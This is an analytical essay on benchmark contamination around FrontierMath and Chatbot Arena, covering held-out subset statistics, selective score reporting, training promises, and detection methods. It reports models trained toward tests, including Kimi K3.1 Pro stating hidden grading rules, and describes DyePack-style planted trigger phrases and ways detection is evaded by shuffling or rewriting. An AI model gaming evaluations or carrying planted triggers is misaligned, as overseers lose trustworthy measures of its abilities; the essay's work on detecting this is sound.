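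Suppose a developer has two candidate reward models. It collects one wrong attempt at each of 237 benchmark problems and compares the steps with the expert solutions. The first reward model approves 30% of the wrong attempts and the second approves 10%. The standard errors are about 3 and 2 points, so the difference is clearly real. The developer keeps the second and uses it to train its main model on thousands of other problems. No benchmark item enters the training data, yet the main model may become better at mathematics in general, because the second reward model rewards bad arguments less often.

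Almost all of this gain would carry over to new problems. The full solutions matter more here than for choosing between model versions, since a final answer can be right even when the argument is wrong. OpenAI could not use the 53 solutions that Epoch AI withheld unless it worked them out itself.

OpenAI could have gotten a similar benefit, though, by paying mathematicians to write similar solutions. Having Epoch AI's solutions would have saved it some months at most.

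### Training data on the same topics

A developer that reads the questions also learns what to train its model on. If the model fails most of the problems in one branch of geometry, the developer can pay specialists to write 500 new problems in that branch, or have another model generate them, and train on those. This would not technically break a promise not to train on the benchmark. McAleese's denial was broader than that promise and would rule this out too for o1 and o3.

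*The Leaderboard Illusion* provides the most direct measurement. It compares three copies of a small model, trained in the same way except that 0%, 30% or 70% of their training examples came from Chatbot Arena. Each copy answered 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the answers against those of a model from Meta.

The first copy won 23.5% of the comparisons, the second 42.7% and the third 49.9%. On MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam, the three scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Training on Arena data more than doubled the win rate on Arena-style questions but did not improve the MMLU score.

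LMArena, which operates Chatbot Arena, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that this test used a fixed set of 500 prompts and an AI judge, so it isn't reliable evidence about human votes on the site. The objection fairly limits what the test can show about the size of the effect. Some of the gain may also be ordinary contamination, because about 7% of Arena's prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

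Developers had very unequal access to these data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all prompts on the site, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights together received less than a third. Entering more versions brought in more data. When the researchers went from one test version to three, the share of prompts they could collect rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

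This kind of preparation can also weaken a test with secret items if those items resemble published ones. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's creators say they believe leading models overfitted to the first two ARC benchmarks, "either incidentally or intentionally", because test puzzles are often very similar to the examples available for training. They advise designers to make private items different in kind from anything public. Branford and Kraft describe a similar suspicion that developers choose training examples that closely resemble SWE-bench tasks.

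One way to detect this is to change the tasks slightly. MaxxBench, a benchmark from 2026, alters the requirements or the starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a test of long programming jobs. Epoch AI notes that DeepSWE's makers wrote its tasks from scratch to limit contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeated the comparison between original and altered tasks on two recent Chinese models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5% on the altered tasks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

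These falls could mean that the developers had tuned their models towards the benchmark, but the altered tasks may simply be harder. A fair check would require testing a model that nobody had tuned for DeepSWE. The same researchers found signs that Kimi K3.1 Pro had learned another benchmark's hidden grading rules, so leaked test material might explain part of its fall.

Tuning for one programming benchmark seems to help little on others, according to work by Shibaev and colleagues cited in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026). Gains may transfer better in mathematics, since a model that learns a technique in number theory can use it on any problem that needs it. But nobody seems to have tested whether practising for FrontierMath makes a model better at other mathematics.

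### Choosing which score to publish

A developer that can run a test in private sees the result first, and can then announce a good score, withhold a poor one, or wait a month and try again. *Benchmarking is Broken* lists unlimited submissions and selective reporting among the practices that current norms often allow. Under the FrontierMath contract, OpenAI couldn't stop Epoch AI from publishing, but OpenAI didn't have to publish its own runs.

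Chatbot Arena is the best-documented case of developers choosing which model version to publish after seeing the scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, and none from university laboratories. To see what a company could gain from repetition alone, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

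LMArena replied, correctly, that the identical copies differed by no more than the margin of error. The margins were about 20 points either way, and if these are the usual 95% intervals, two identical models would typically score about 12 points apart. But a company that is allowed to enter both copies and publish the higher score benefits from this noise.

The two sides disagree more sharply about the size of the benefit. The paper's simulated gain is unreliable because it is about 100 points for ten versions in the summary but about 50 points for twenty in the main text. The operators say the paper's result depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. In their own simulation, the best of 50 identical entries gained about 11 points after 3,000 votes.

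*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operators' side, adds that the paper mixes up two reasons one version of a model may score higher than another, quality and luck. According to the note, helping a developer find the best version is "part of a benchmark's job". Only the effect of luck is a fault, and on Chatbot Arena it fades as new visitors vote on the winning version.

This is a good defence of Chatbot Arena, but it would not work for a fixed test. If a model ranks first partly because it happens to suit those particular 237 problems, retesting it on them will not remove the advantage, and only new problems will.

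Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, a developer that competes on the site and had complained about its treatment there, as the paper acknowledges. LMArena, which was defending its own leaderboard, denies favouring anyone and says any company could enter as many versions as it had capacity to test.

The operators stressed that they publish a score only for the model a company releases. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison replied that this missed the main point, because companies could still enter dozens of models and release only the one with the highest score. Readers then can't tell how many models the company tried, so they can't correct the score for luck.

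Companies can choose between test setups as well as between models. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported an ARC-AGI-3 score of 99.9%. ARC Prize published the full table that day, and The Next Web highlighted the 62.7% score from the standard setup in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Readers could see both scores only because an outside evaluator had run the tests and published all the results. When OpenAI ran FrontierMath itself in December 2024, no outsider had a comparable table.

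*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends that Chatbot Arena publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company may test at once, for example to three. LMArena agreed to a milder rule. If a company has tested more than ten versions in parallel, it will mark the released model's score as provisional until the model has 2,000 new votes.

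## What a withheld subset of problems can and cannot show

Outsiders cannot watch a developer choose its training data or model versions, but they can check the scores for signs of an unfair advantage. If a model does better on problems its developer holds than on equally hard problems the developer lacks, something other than mathematical ability probably explains the difference. Epoch AI withholds part of FrontierMath from OpenAI so that it can make this comparison. Its published results for several OpenAI models show no significant advantage on the problems OpenAI holds. This is mildly reassuring, but the withheld sets are so small that a model could have learned dozens of answers without producing a clear gap.

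### What makes the comparison fair

In the invented test from earlier, a model solved 90% of the 80 items its developer had and 60% of the 20 the developer didn't have. Training on the answers would explain this gap. But the evaluator may have withheld harder items, or the model may have scored low on those 20 by chance.

The best protection against unequal difficulty is to draw the withheld items at random. A random draw can still put more hard items in one set, but the usual margin of error accounts for that. It does not cover the difference in difficulty that may arise if an evaluator withholds, say, the items that mathematicians sent in last. The sets also have to be large enough to distinguish a real gap from chance, and the developer must not have the withheld material.

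Withheld problems are hard to keep secret because testing a model means sending it the questions, and leading models usually run on computers their developers control. Epoch AI tested GPT-5.2 Pro on Tier 4 by hand on the ChatGPT website, so the text of the withheld problems went to OpenAI's servers. Nothing suggests that OpenAI kept or studied them. But withheld problems become less secure with each test, because the developer gets another chance to keep or study them.

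Epoch AI takes some precautions to stop developers from collecting test problems when it evaluates their models. For *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, a study Google commissioned, Epoch AI's staff set the Gemini app not to store their conversations or use them for training. Epoch AI also ran DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model, on another company's servers for data security. The first precaution relies on the developer honouring its own settings. The second works only when a company other than the developer can run the model.

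### OpenAI's scores on each set

In the table below, "accessible" problems are those for which OpenAI has both the statement and the solution. The figures come from three posts by Epoch AI, which gave some of them only as percentages. All the figures predate the correction of June 2026. The last column gives the p-value from Fisher's exact test, which is the probability that, if access made no difference, a random division of the problems would split the solved ones at least this unevenly.

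| Model and problem set | Accessible problems solved | Held-out problems solved | Gap | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4, two runs combined | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | −14 points | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | −32 points | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | −30 points | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 123 of 237 (52%) | 22 of 53 (42%) | +10 points | about 0.2 |

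Only the last row shows the pattern that would suggest an unfair advantage. On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems OpenAI had never received as files. The January 2026 grading fix credited GPT-5 Pro with one more solved problem, but the model still solved more of the held-out ones, whichever set that problem belongs to.

Epoch AI pointed out that neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's gaps was statistically significant. It summed up GPT-5.2 Pro's result as "no evidence of over-fitting", which is true, but the comparison could also have been too weak to detect over-fitting.

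### How large a gap would show

The standard error of the gap between the two sets is

√(p(1−p) × (1/a + 1/h))

where p is the model's overall success rate, a is the number of accessible problems and h is the number held out. With a success rate of 50%, this comes to 7.6 points on Tiers 1–3 and 14.6 points on Tier 4.

Researchers often want a test that detects a real effect 80% of the time and falsely reports one only 5% of the time when there is none. This requires a true gap of about 2.8 standard errors, which in Epoch AI's comparison is about 21 points on Tiers 1–3 and about 41 points on Tier 4.

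A model would have to memorise many of the accessible answers to produce a 21-point gap. Suppose it can solve 42% of the problems without memorised answers. Each memorised answer helps only if the model would otherwise have failed that problem, which happens 58% of the time. To gain 21 points, it would have to memorise 21/58 of the accessible answers, or 36%, which is about 86 of the 237.

If 20 answers accidentally ended up in the training data, the model would gain about 5 points on the accessible problems. Comparing its scores on the accessible and withheld problems would detect this only about one time in ten. The comparison would also usually miss the effect of luck in choosing between model versions, since picking the best of twenty adds only about 5 points at a true success rate of 25%.

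GPT-5.4 Pro's 10-point gap on Tiers 1–3 is therefore hard to interpret. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to +25 points, which includes both no advantage and a very large one. We can conclude only that wholesale memorisation is unlikely, because a model that had learned all 237 answers would have scored close to 100% on those problems, not 52%.

Running a model more often does little to reduce the uncertainty in the gap between its scores on the two sets. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), GPT-5 was run 32 times on the 290 problems in Tiers 1–3. It solved an average of 85 in a single run and 101 in two runs combined, so two runs disagree on only about 11% of the problems. Most of the uncertainty comes from which problems happen to be in each set, which repeated runs don't change. Even averaging an unlimited number of GPT-5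 runs would reduce the standard error of the gap only from 6.9 points to 5.9. Reducing it further would require Epoch AI to withhold more problems.

### Why the Tier 4 gap may run the wrong way

Having the answers is very unlikely to make a model score worse, so the reversed gap on Tier 4 may be due to chance instead. A result as lopsided as GPT-5.2 Pro's should occur by chance about 3% of the time. If the table's four comparisons were independent, there would be roughly an 11% chance of at least one looking this unusual.

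The three Tier 4 results are not independent, though. They involve the same 48 problems, and a newer model mostly solves the problems that earlier models solved, plus a few more. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of the 13 problems that any model had solved before it. Three models doing better on the held-out set is therefore not much stronger evidence than one model doing so.

The other likely explanation is that the held-out Tier 4 problems are easier. Epoch AI's posts do not explain how it chose them, so it isn't clear whether the split was random. For Tiers 1–3, a random draw from all the problems looks unlikely. OpenAI had many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3, as The Decoder reported, and Epoch AI was still "finalizing" the holdout set the following month. Epoch AI could not withhold solutions that OpenAI already had, so unless it had set some aside at random from the start,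 it must have chosen from the remaining problems, perhaps those that arrived last.

Errors in the benchmark may also have been unevenly split between the accessible and withheld problems. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems in Tiers 1–3, and assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious. It later found errors in 42% of the whole benchmark. If more of the faulty Tier 4 problems were in the accessible set, every model that had not benefited from prior access would have scored lower on that set than on the withheld one.

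A difference in difficulty between the accessible and held-out problems can hide cheating as well as imitate it. Suppose that without leaked answers, a model would have solved only 2 of the 28 accessible problems and 10 of the 20 held-out ones, because the held-out problems are much easier. If leaked answers then gave it three more accessible problems, it would score 5 of 28 and 10 of 20, which are GPT-5.2 Pro's actual results. There is no reason to think this happened, but the scores alone can't rule it out.

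### Comparing OpenAI's gap with its rivals'

Epoch AI could account for differences in difficulty by calculating the same gap for models from Google, Anthropic and other developers that had neither the problems nor the solutions. If those models also score 10 points higher on the Tiers 1–3 problems that OpenAI could access, those problems are probably easier, which would explain OpenAI's gap. If they score equally well on both sets, OpenAI's 10-point gap needs another explanation.

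Comparing Claude Opus 4.7's scores on the held-out problems and the rest would also help readers judge whether OpenAI's lead is real. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists scores on Tiers 1–3 of 50.0% for GPT-5.4 Pro and 43.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved only 42% of the held-out problems. If that is its true level on the whole benchmark, its lead over Claude disappears. The lead is real if the held-out problems are simply harder, in which case Claude will have done worse on them too.

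Other developers' models should make good controls because leading models tend to solve the same problems. Epoch AI sorted its test runs into six groups, mostly by model. Of the 165 problems in Tiers 1–3 that any model had solved by October 2025, 140 had been solved in at least two groups. Some of that overlap is between OpenAI's own models, since at least three of the groups contained only those. Still, Epoch AI concluded that models from different developers do not have very different skills.

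This similarity also makes the comparison more precise, because much of the luck in how the problems were divided affects every model alike. If m rival models are about as able as OpenAI's, and any two models' results have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the difference between OpenAI's gap and the rivals' average gap is

√(p(1−p) × (1−ρ) × (1 + 1/m) × (1/a + 1/h))

Nobody has published ρ for FrontierMath. The table assumes 0.6, roughly the figure for image classifiers on ImageNet, and a success rate of 50%.

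| Smallest gap the comparison would reliably find | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model alone | 21 points | 41 points |
| Against one rival model | 19 points | 37 points |
| Against five rival models | 15 points | 28 points |

Even the best of these comparisons would miss a modest leak. Their main advantage is that they remain fair when the evaluator did not divide the problems at random, as long as the harder set is harder by about the same amount for each developer's models.

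Epoch AI's posts give the split only for OpenAI's models. When Epoch ran GPT-5 Pro, Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and xAI's Grok 4 Heavy on Tier 4, it broke down the solved problems by set only for GPT-5 Pro. Epoch has the results for each problem, so it could presumably calculate the missing figures without new testing. Publishing them would reveal nothing about the problems.

A Google system allows a partial comparison. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes AI agents, built on Gemini 3.1, that work together on a mathematical problem for hours or days. Epoch AI's staff entered the Tier 4 problems and collected the answers themselves, and Google's developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work on them. The system solved 23 of the 48 problems, including three that no earlier system had solved. It missed two that some earlier system had solved, so earlier systems must have solved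 22 between them.

GPT-5.4 Pro's 18 solved problems were among those 22. Google's system missed only two of the 22, so it must have solved at least 16 of GPT-5.4 Pro's 18, including at least five of the seven accessible ones. Its developers had never seen the problems, so this result makes it less likely that GPT-5.4 Pro needed leaked answers, although it could still have used them.

The two tests were run under different conditions. Google's system had up to 48 hours per problem and no limit on how much text it could generate, while Epoch AI's standard setup has a fixed limit. Google's test also came later. An equally good rival at the time GPT-5.4 Pro set its record would have been more informative.

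The published totals are not enough to work out the Google system's own gap. It could have solved anywhere from 9 to 18 of the 20 held-out problems, depending on which set some of its solved problems belong to. Its scores could therefore range from 50% on the accessible set and 45% on the held-out set to 18% and 90%. If the solved problems whose set is unknown divide roughly in proportion to the numbers still available in each set, it solved about 11 accessible problems (39%) and 12 held-out ones (60%). That would be a reversed gap of about 21 points, which would suggest that the held-out problems really are easier. This split is only a guess, but Epoch AI could replace it with the actual split by publishing a single number.

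Another result from October 2025 is worth checking the same way. Epoch AI found that ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI model that can browse the web, had solved 14 problems in Tiers 1–3 that no other model had. Epoch AI attributed this to web search, since some problems require adapting obscure published results. That is plausible. Epoch AI wrote elsewhere that Deep Think could also search the web, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but Deep Think had only one run and ChatGPT Agent had sixteen. If most of the 14 problems were held out, access to the solutions could not explain the result. Finding that all 14 were accessible would show much less, because about 82% of the problems are accessible and this would happen by chance about 6% of the time.

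### Withholding only the solutions

For Tiers 1–3, OpenAI has the statements of the held-out problems but not their solutions. Romer objected that OpenAI could still obtain the answers, and it can now use its own models to produce many of them. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 42% of the held-out problems in one attempt. FrontierMath answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, so if a model keeps reaching the same answer, it is probably not guessing, although it may be repeating a mistake.

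A developer could also learn withheld answers from the grading. OpenAI ran the 16 tests of ChatGPT Agent itself, and Epoch AI graded them. In its account, Epoch AI doesn't say whether it gave OpenAI marks for individual problems or only totals. With individual marks, OpenAI could have seen which of the model's answers to the held-out problems were right. The model solved 142 of the 290 problems at least once in those tests, so if the held-out problems were typical, individual marks would have revealed about 26 of the 53 withheld answers. An evaluator can easily avoid this by reporting only totals.

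If OpenAI obtained the withheld answers in one of these ways and trained on them, its models would improve on both sets and the gap would shrink. A small gap on Tiers 1–3 is therefore reassuring only about answers that OpenAI received from Epoch AI. It is quite good evidence against a large accident of the most likely kind, in which someone copies the file of solutions into the training data.

OpenAI could also use the statements to choose training material on the same topics, which would raise its scores on both accessible and held-out problems. Tier 4 gives more protection, because Epoch AI withholds the statements as well. But material OpenAI bought after studying the 28 accessible problems in that tier could still help with held-out problems in the same branches.

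### Real improvement leaves no gap

A holdout set can't show whether access to the other problems helped a developer build a better model sooner. If OpenAI uses those problems to pick a training method that makes the model better at mathematics, its score on the held-out problems will rise too. The held-out score will be accurate, so there will be no gap between the scores on the two sets to reveal the advantage.

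A customer who wants to know how good GPT-5.4 Pro is at mathematics can take some comfort from Epoch AI's results. But comparing scores on the withheld problems with scores on the rest does not address the objections that OpenAI had a useful tool its rivals lacked or that the benchmark sped up AI development. This would be true even with a much larger holdout set.

An outsider would instead need to know how quickly OpenAI would have improved without the benchmark. Comparing OpenAI with Google and Anthropic gives only a rough idea, because the companies also differ in money, staff and computing power. OpenAI's records of which tests it ran before each decision would be more useful.

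### What the corrected answers reveal

The errors in FrontierMath provided another way to check for memorisation. A model that had memorised the old answer key would have lost points when Epoch AI corrected it, while one that had solved the problems itself would have gained them. Scores rose for every model, including OpenAI's.

This is evidence against heavy memorisation, but the score can rise even if the model has memorised quite a lot of the answers. The next table uses an invented model that can solve 60% of the problems without relying on memorised answers. It assumes that the answer key was originally wrong for 42% of the problems, and that the model always repeats an answer it has memorised.

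| Share of old answers memorised | Score before the correction | Score after the correction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35% | 60% | +25 points |
| 10% | 41% | 60% | +18 points |
| 20% | 48% | 60% | +12 points |
| 40% | 61% | 59% | −2 points |

In this example, the score falls only if the model has memorised more than about 37% of the answers. The size of the rise is more informative than its direction, but nobody knows how much an OpenAI model that had not memorised any answers should have gained. The best guide is again how rival models did. Epoch AI reported that the ranking of the models stayed similar, which suggests that OpenAI's models did not gain much less than the others. However, a ranking can stay the same while the gaps between the models' scores change.

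GPT-5 Pro is one OpenAI model with published scores on both versions of Tier 4. After the January repair, it had solved 7 of 48 problems, or 15%. Epoch AI lists it at 8 of 41, or 19.5%, on the corrected version. Much of that increase comes from removing seven problems from the set, and one extra success is well within the normal variation between runs, so GPT-5 Pro's result provides little evidence on the question.

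The argument also depends on the errors being in the answer key, but Epoch AI corrected faulty problem statements and grading programs too. If the evaluator sent the developer an updated file, the developer's later models may have learned the corrected answers, so the argument works best for models finished before June 2026.

Epoch AI could run a sharper test by comparing the models' answers with the errors in the old answer key. If an OpenAI model gave the same wrong answer as the key, it might have memorised it, since few of these answers are easy to hit by accident. It might also have made the same mistake as the problem's author, which is quite likely when the mistake is a natural one. Rival models would make natural mistakes too, so Epoch AI would need to look for wrong answers from the key that OpenAI's models give much more often than the others do, mainly on problems OpenAI could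 access.

Misprinted problems are especially useful for telling whether a model solved a problem or recalled its answer, because a model that works from the printed text will reach a different answer from the one in the key. The models that correctly answered Epoch AI's misprinted sample problem as printed evidently worked it out, even though the problem was online and anyone could have trained on it. Epoch AI could check its old test records for the same behaviour on misprinted private problems.

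Those old records matter more now that the newest models solve nearly every problem. A model that solves every problem has no gap between the two sets, whether or not its developer trained on the answers. Epoch AI's late August and September 2026 results on the corrected Tier 4 include 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, 97.6% for its GPT-6 Astra and 95% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

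## Whether a promise not to train can be enforced or checked

Comparing scores on held-out and accessible problems can miss dozens of memorised answers, so trust in OpenAI's FrontierMath results depends partly on its promise not to train on the problems. Besiroglu called this promise "a verbal agreement that these materials will not be used in model training" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). A written promise would be easier to enforce, but neither kind is easy to check, because outsiders can detect only some of the ways a developer might break it.

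### What a spoken promise leaves out

Besiroglu's sentence leaves out which models the promise covers and how long it lasts. "Training" might or might not include training on reworded problems, and it probably doesn't include choosing between model versions by their scores.

Many legal systems will enforce a spoken promise, but whoever relies on it has to prove what the other side said. That gets harder as people change jobs, and new employees may never hear of the promise. Written contracts often contain a clause saying that the document is the whole agreement, which can cancel earlier spoken promises. OpenAI and Epoch AI had a contract, and Epoch AI's published summary of it covers ownership, sharing and publicity but not training. If the contract contains a whole-agreement clause, the spoken promise may have little legal force.

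The promise matters more than usual because OpenAI owns the problems. If a stranger copied the file and trained a model on it, OpenAI could sue under copyright or trade-secret law. Epoch AI presumably can't sue OpenAI under either, so the promise may be the only legal limit on how OpenAI uses the problems.

It's also unclear who would enforce the promise. The mathematicians and the public relied on it, but OpenAI made it to Epoch AI. To enforce it, Epoch AI would have to sue a client that was still paying it for other work in 2026. It would also struggle to price its loss, which would mostly be damage to its reputation.

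On LessWrong, one commenter urged Epoch AI to get the agreement in writing, and there was an offer to bet at even odds that OpenAI would refuse. A mathematician who had written problems for the benchmark replied that a written agreement wouldn't be very reassuring either, because it wasn't clear how anyone would check that OpenAI had kept it. Another commenter accepted this but thought it would be mildly informative if OpenAI were willing to sign, and that a binding agreement would put the company at greater legal risk if a whistleblower revealed a breach.

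Both points seem right. Writing a promise down doesn't help anyone discover a breach, but it makes the consequences of a discovered breach more serious. It also gives Epoch AI firmer grounds to sue, and a court could then order OpenAI to hand over internal records.

### What an adequate agreement would say

McAleese's denial, which went well beyond training on the problems themselves, is a good starting point for the wording. A fuller agreement might say, in plain words:

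- OpenAI will not train any model, at any stage, on the problems, the solutions or its models' attempts at them.
- It will not train on paraphrases, translations or variants of the problems, or on new problems that people or models wrote with these in view.
- It will run the test only on finished models, or else publish how many versions it scored before choosing one.
- It will give the files only to named people. Contractors, and any company that later acquires the files, must accept the same terms.
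- It will log every test run and every time someone opens the files, with the date, the person and the model version, and keep the logs for five years.
- An independent auditor may read the logs and search the training data for the problems.
- If OpenAI breaks these terms, even by accident, it will tell Epoch AI within 30 days, publicly withdraw the affected scores and pay a fixed sum. It will not punish employees who report a breach.

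A developer would probably resist the limit on test runs most, because a company that commissions a hard test presumably wants to use it while building models. But without that limit, the developer keeps most of the advantage.

Publishing the number of versions is a reasonable compromise. If OpenAI said it had scored five versions on 237 problems, readers would know that luck could have raised the best score by up to about 3 points.

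A fixed payment for breaking the promise is unlikely to deter a developer by itself. If an inflated score is worth $5 million to a company and the chance of discovery is 10%, the payment has to exceed $50 million to make cheating unprofitable. A small nonprofit is unlikely to get a large company to agree to that, and American courts generally refuse to enforce a sum far above a reasonable estimate of the loss. Logs and audits would probably deter cheating more effectively, because they raise the chance of discovery.

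Developers do accept some duties of this kind, such as the reporting rule for buyers of Epoch AI's Open Problems programs. But Epoch AI's summary of the FrontierMath contract mentions no logs, audits or penalties, though the contract itself may. The NAAIMES guide for evaluators suggests keeping the questions, the answers or both private to reduce the risk of contamination, which makes the developer's promise less important.

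### Models that recite test items

The most direct sign that a model trained on a benchmark is that it writes out test items that were not in its prompt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* looked for this in four base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another item from the same test as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question and reference answer, with no differences except in capitals and spacing.

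ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 80% of GSM8K. It also copied a misspelling, "examble", from the original file. A comparable model from DeepSeek reproduced 9% of HumanEval and under 1% of GSM8K. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it went from first to last among the four models. The drop probably overstates how much the leaks raised ERNIE's score, since it could presumably have solved some of those items without having seen them.

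A model that recites most of a test has almost certainly trained on it, though perhaps by accident, since these tests are public. But a model may also have trained on a test it can't recite. None of the four models reproduced any item from MATH-500, a public set of math problems, which could mean that they never trained on it or only that they learned it less thoroughly.

A finished assistant can also reveal that it was trained on a benchmark by stating rules that appear only in the hidden tests. One task in Terminal-Bench, a test of computer work, asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach but doesn't specify vocal ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave the four exact ranges that the hidden test checks.

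That example alone is weak evidence, because vocal ranges are fairly standard in choral music. But Kimi K3.1 Pro listed apparent hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 of 66 for the earlier Kimi K3. In an earlier audit by Schaeffer and Räuker, the newer model kept following a hidden rule even after the auditors changed the task to contradict it, which is hard to explain as a good guess. An automatic judge counted the matches, so some may be false positives.

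These methods would be harder to use on OpenAI's models because OpenAI sells finished assistants, which normally stop after answering. Epoch AI has the FrontierMath problems and could recognise them in a model's output, so it could instead give a model the first half of a problem and check whether it completes the rest word for word. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cautions that when a prompt includes part of a question, the model's completion may have other explanations. A long exact match on a private research problem would still be strong evidence that the text was in the training data.

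### Marker strings and the order of the items

An evaluator can make recitation easier to recognise by marking its files with a canary string, a long run of random characters that appears nowhere else. If a model can complete the string from its first half, it has almost certainly trained on a file that contained it, since the chance of guessing even ten random digits is 1 in 10 billion. An honest developer can also search its training data for the string and remove any file that contains it.

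A marker string is easily lost, because anyone who copies only the problems into a new file leaves it behind, perhaps unintentionally. A model trained on the string only once may also be unable to reproduce it.

Researchers can also test for training on the items without adding anything to them, by checking whether a model prefers them in their original order. The method comes from Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*. It works as follows:

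1. The evaluator puts the items in a random order before releasing the file.
2. The tester asks how probable the model finds the whole file in that order.
3. The tester shuffles the items many times and asks the same about each new order.
4. A model that never saw the file has no reason to prefer the original order, while a model that memorised the file will find it more probable than most of the others.

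Five items, for example, have 120 possible orders, so a model that never saw the file would rank the original order first 1 time in 120. With larger files, the tester splits the items into groups and combines the results. The tester chooses the rate of false alarms in advance, commonly 5%.

Oren and colleagues trained a small model on text that included ten test sets, each copied between 1 and 100 times. Their method detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times and none of the three that appeared once. In further trials, detection became reliable at around four copies.

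The method needs the probability that a model assigns to text the tester supplies, which developers of closed models often don't reveal. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) point out in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* that shuffling the items before training stops the method from working. Developers routinely shuffle training examples, so they could do this without meaning to hide anything. FrontierMath is also small for this purpose, since OpenAI has 290 private problems from Tiers 1–3 and the smallest sets in the experiment had about 500 items.

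### Signals planted in the items

Evaluators can get stronger evidence by planting a signal in the items before sharing them. *DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, named after the packets of dye that banks hide among banknotes to mark robbers.

The evaluator mixes fake items into the test file. Each fake item contains one of several trigger phrases, such as an invitation to trust your intuition, and the evaluator picks an answer option at random for each phrase. A model that trains on the file learns to choose that option whenever the phrase appears, while a model that never saw the file can match the evaluator's choice only by chance.

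With B trigger phrases and K answer options, the chance that an innocent model matches at least t of the evaluator's choices is

Σ C(B, i) × (1/K)^i × (1 − 1/K)^(B−i), summed from i = t to B

where C(B, i) is the number of ways to choose i phrases out of B. With one phrase and ten options, an innocent model would match 10% of the time, which is far too often to support an accusation. With eight phrases, it would match seven or more only about once in 1.4 million tries.

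Cheng and colleagues trained five models on such a file for one pass. All five then matched at least seven of the eight choices, while copies not trained on the file matched at most one. The tester needs only the models' answers, so the method works on closed models.

The fake items took up a tenth of the test, and the signal was weaker when the test was small. Cheng and colleagues don't promise to catch every contaminated model, since a developer might find and remove the signal. In FrontierMath, a fake item would be a problem with a deliberately false solution, and a mathematician at OpenAI might notice it.

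A subtler method hides the signal in the wording. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) rephrased benchmark questions with a model that slightly favoured a secret list of words. A model that trains on the rephrased questions picks up some of that preference. Huang and colleagues note that the most sensitive way to detect this preference needs the model's probabilities for each next word, which again rules out most closed models.

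Huang and colleagues designed a method that needs only the text a model generates. They secretly choose 250 random pairs of common words and edit the test items so that the two words in each pair appear together more often. They then ask the suspect model to write a quiz question 20,000 times and check whether the words in the secret pairs appear together more often than those in other pairs.

They tried this on four small models and three benchmarks, with 1,000 items from each benchmark. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the method detected training in 58 of 60 runs. Detection became harder when they mixed the items with other text. When the items made up 3.3% of the training text, the typical result was still significant for all four models, but at 0.7% it was significant only for the two larger ones. They trained the models on the items in a short final stage, and did not test whether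 the signal would survive if the items were in the much larger body of text that a model learns from first.

The edits might also ruin some problems in a test like FrontierMath. According to an AI judge, about 4% of the edited MMLU questions no longer had the same answer. In research mathematics, changing a single word can make a problem false or trivial, so someone would have to check every edit.

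Rewriting the items can remove these signals, and Huang and colleagues say that no watermark is safe against unlimited rewriting. But some signals are harder to remove. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* that planted behaviour usually survived when a model generated new training examples from the items and a filter removed close copies.

All of these signals have to be added before the files are shared. Epoch AI can't add one to the files OpenAI has had since 2024 or 2025, but it could add one to any corrected or new problems it sends.

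Contamination that outsiders can't detect can still inflate scores. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, found that models could keep inflated scores while most existing detection methods did little better than guessing. Even a small amount of contamination can have an effect. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, eight contaminated steps out of 10,000 raised the scores of small models by about 10%, though Oren and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single copy of a test in the training data barely changed the score.

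### Leaks while testing a model

Testing a closed model can also leak the questions to its developer. Most evaluators send them through an API, which lets one program send requests to another over the internet, and the developer may log those requests. If someone later collects training data from the logs, the next model can be trained on the questions without anyone intending to cheat.

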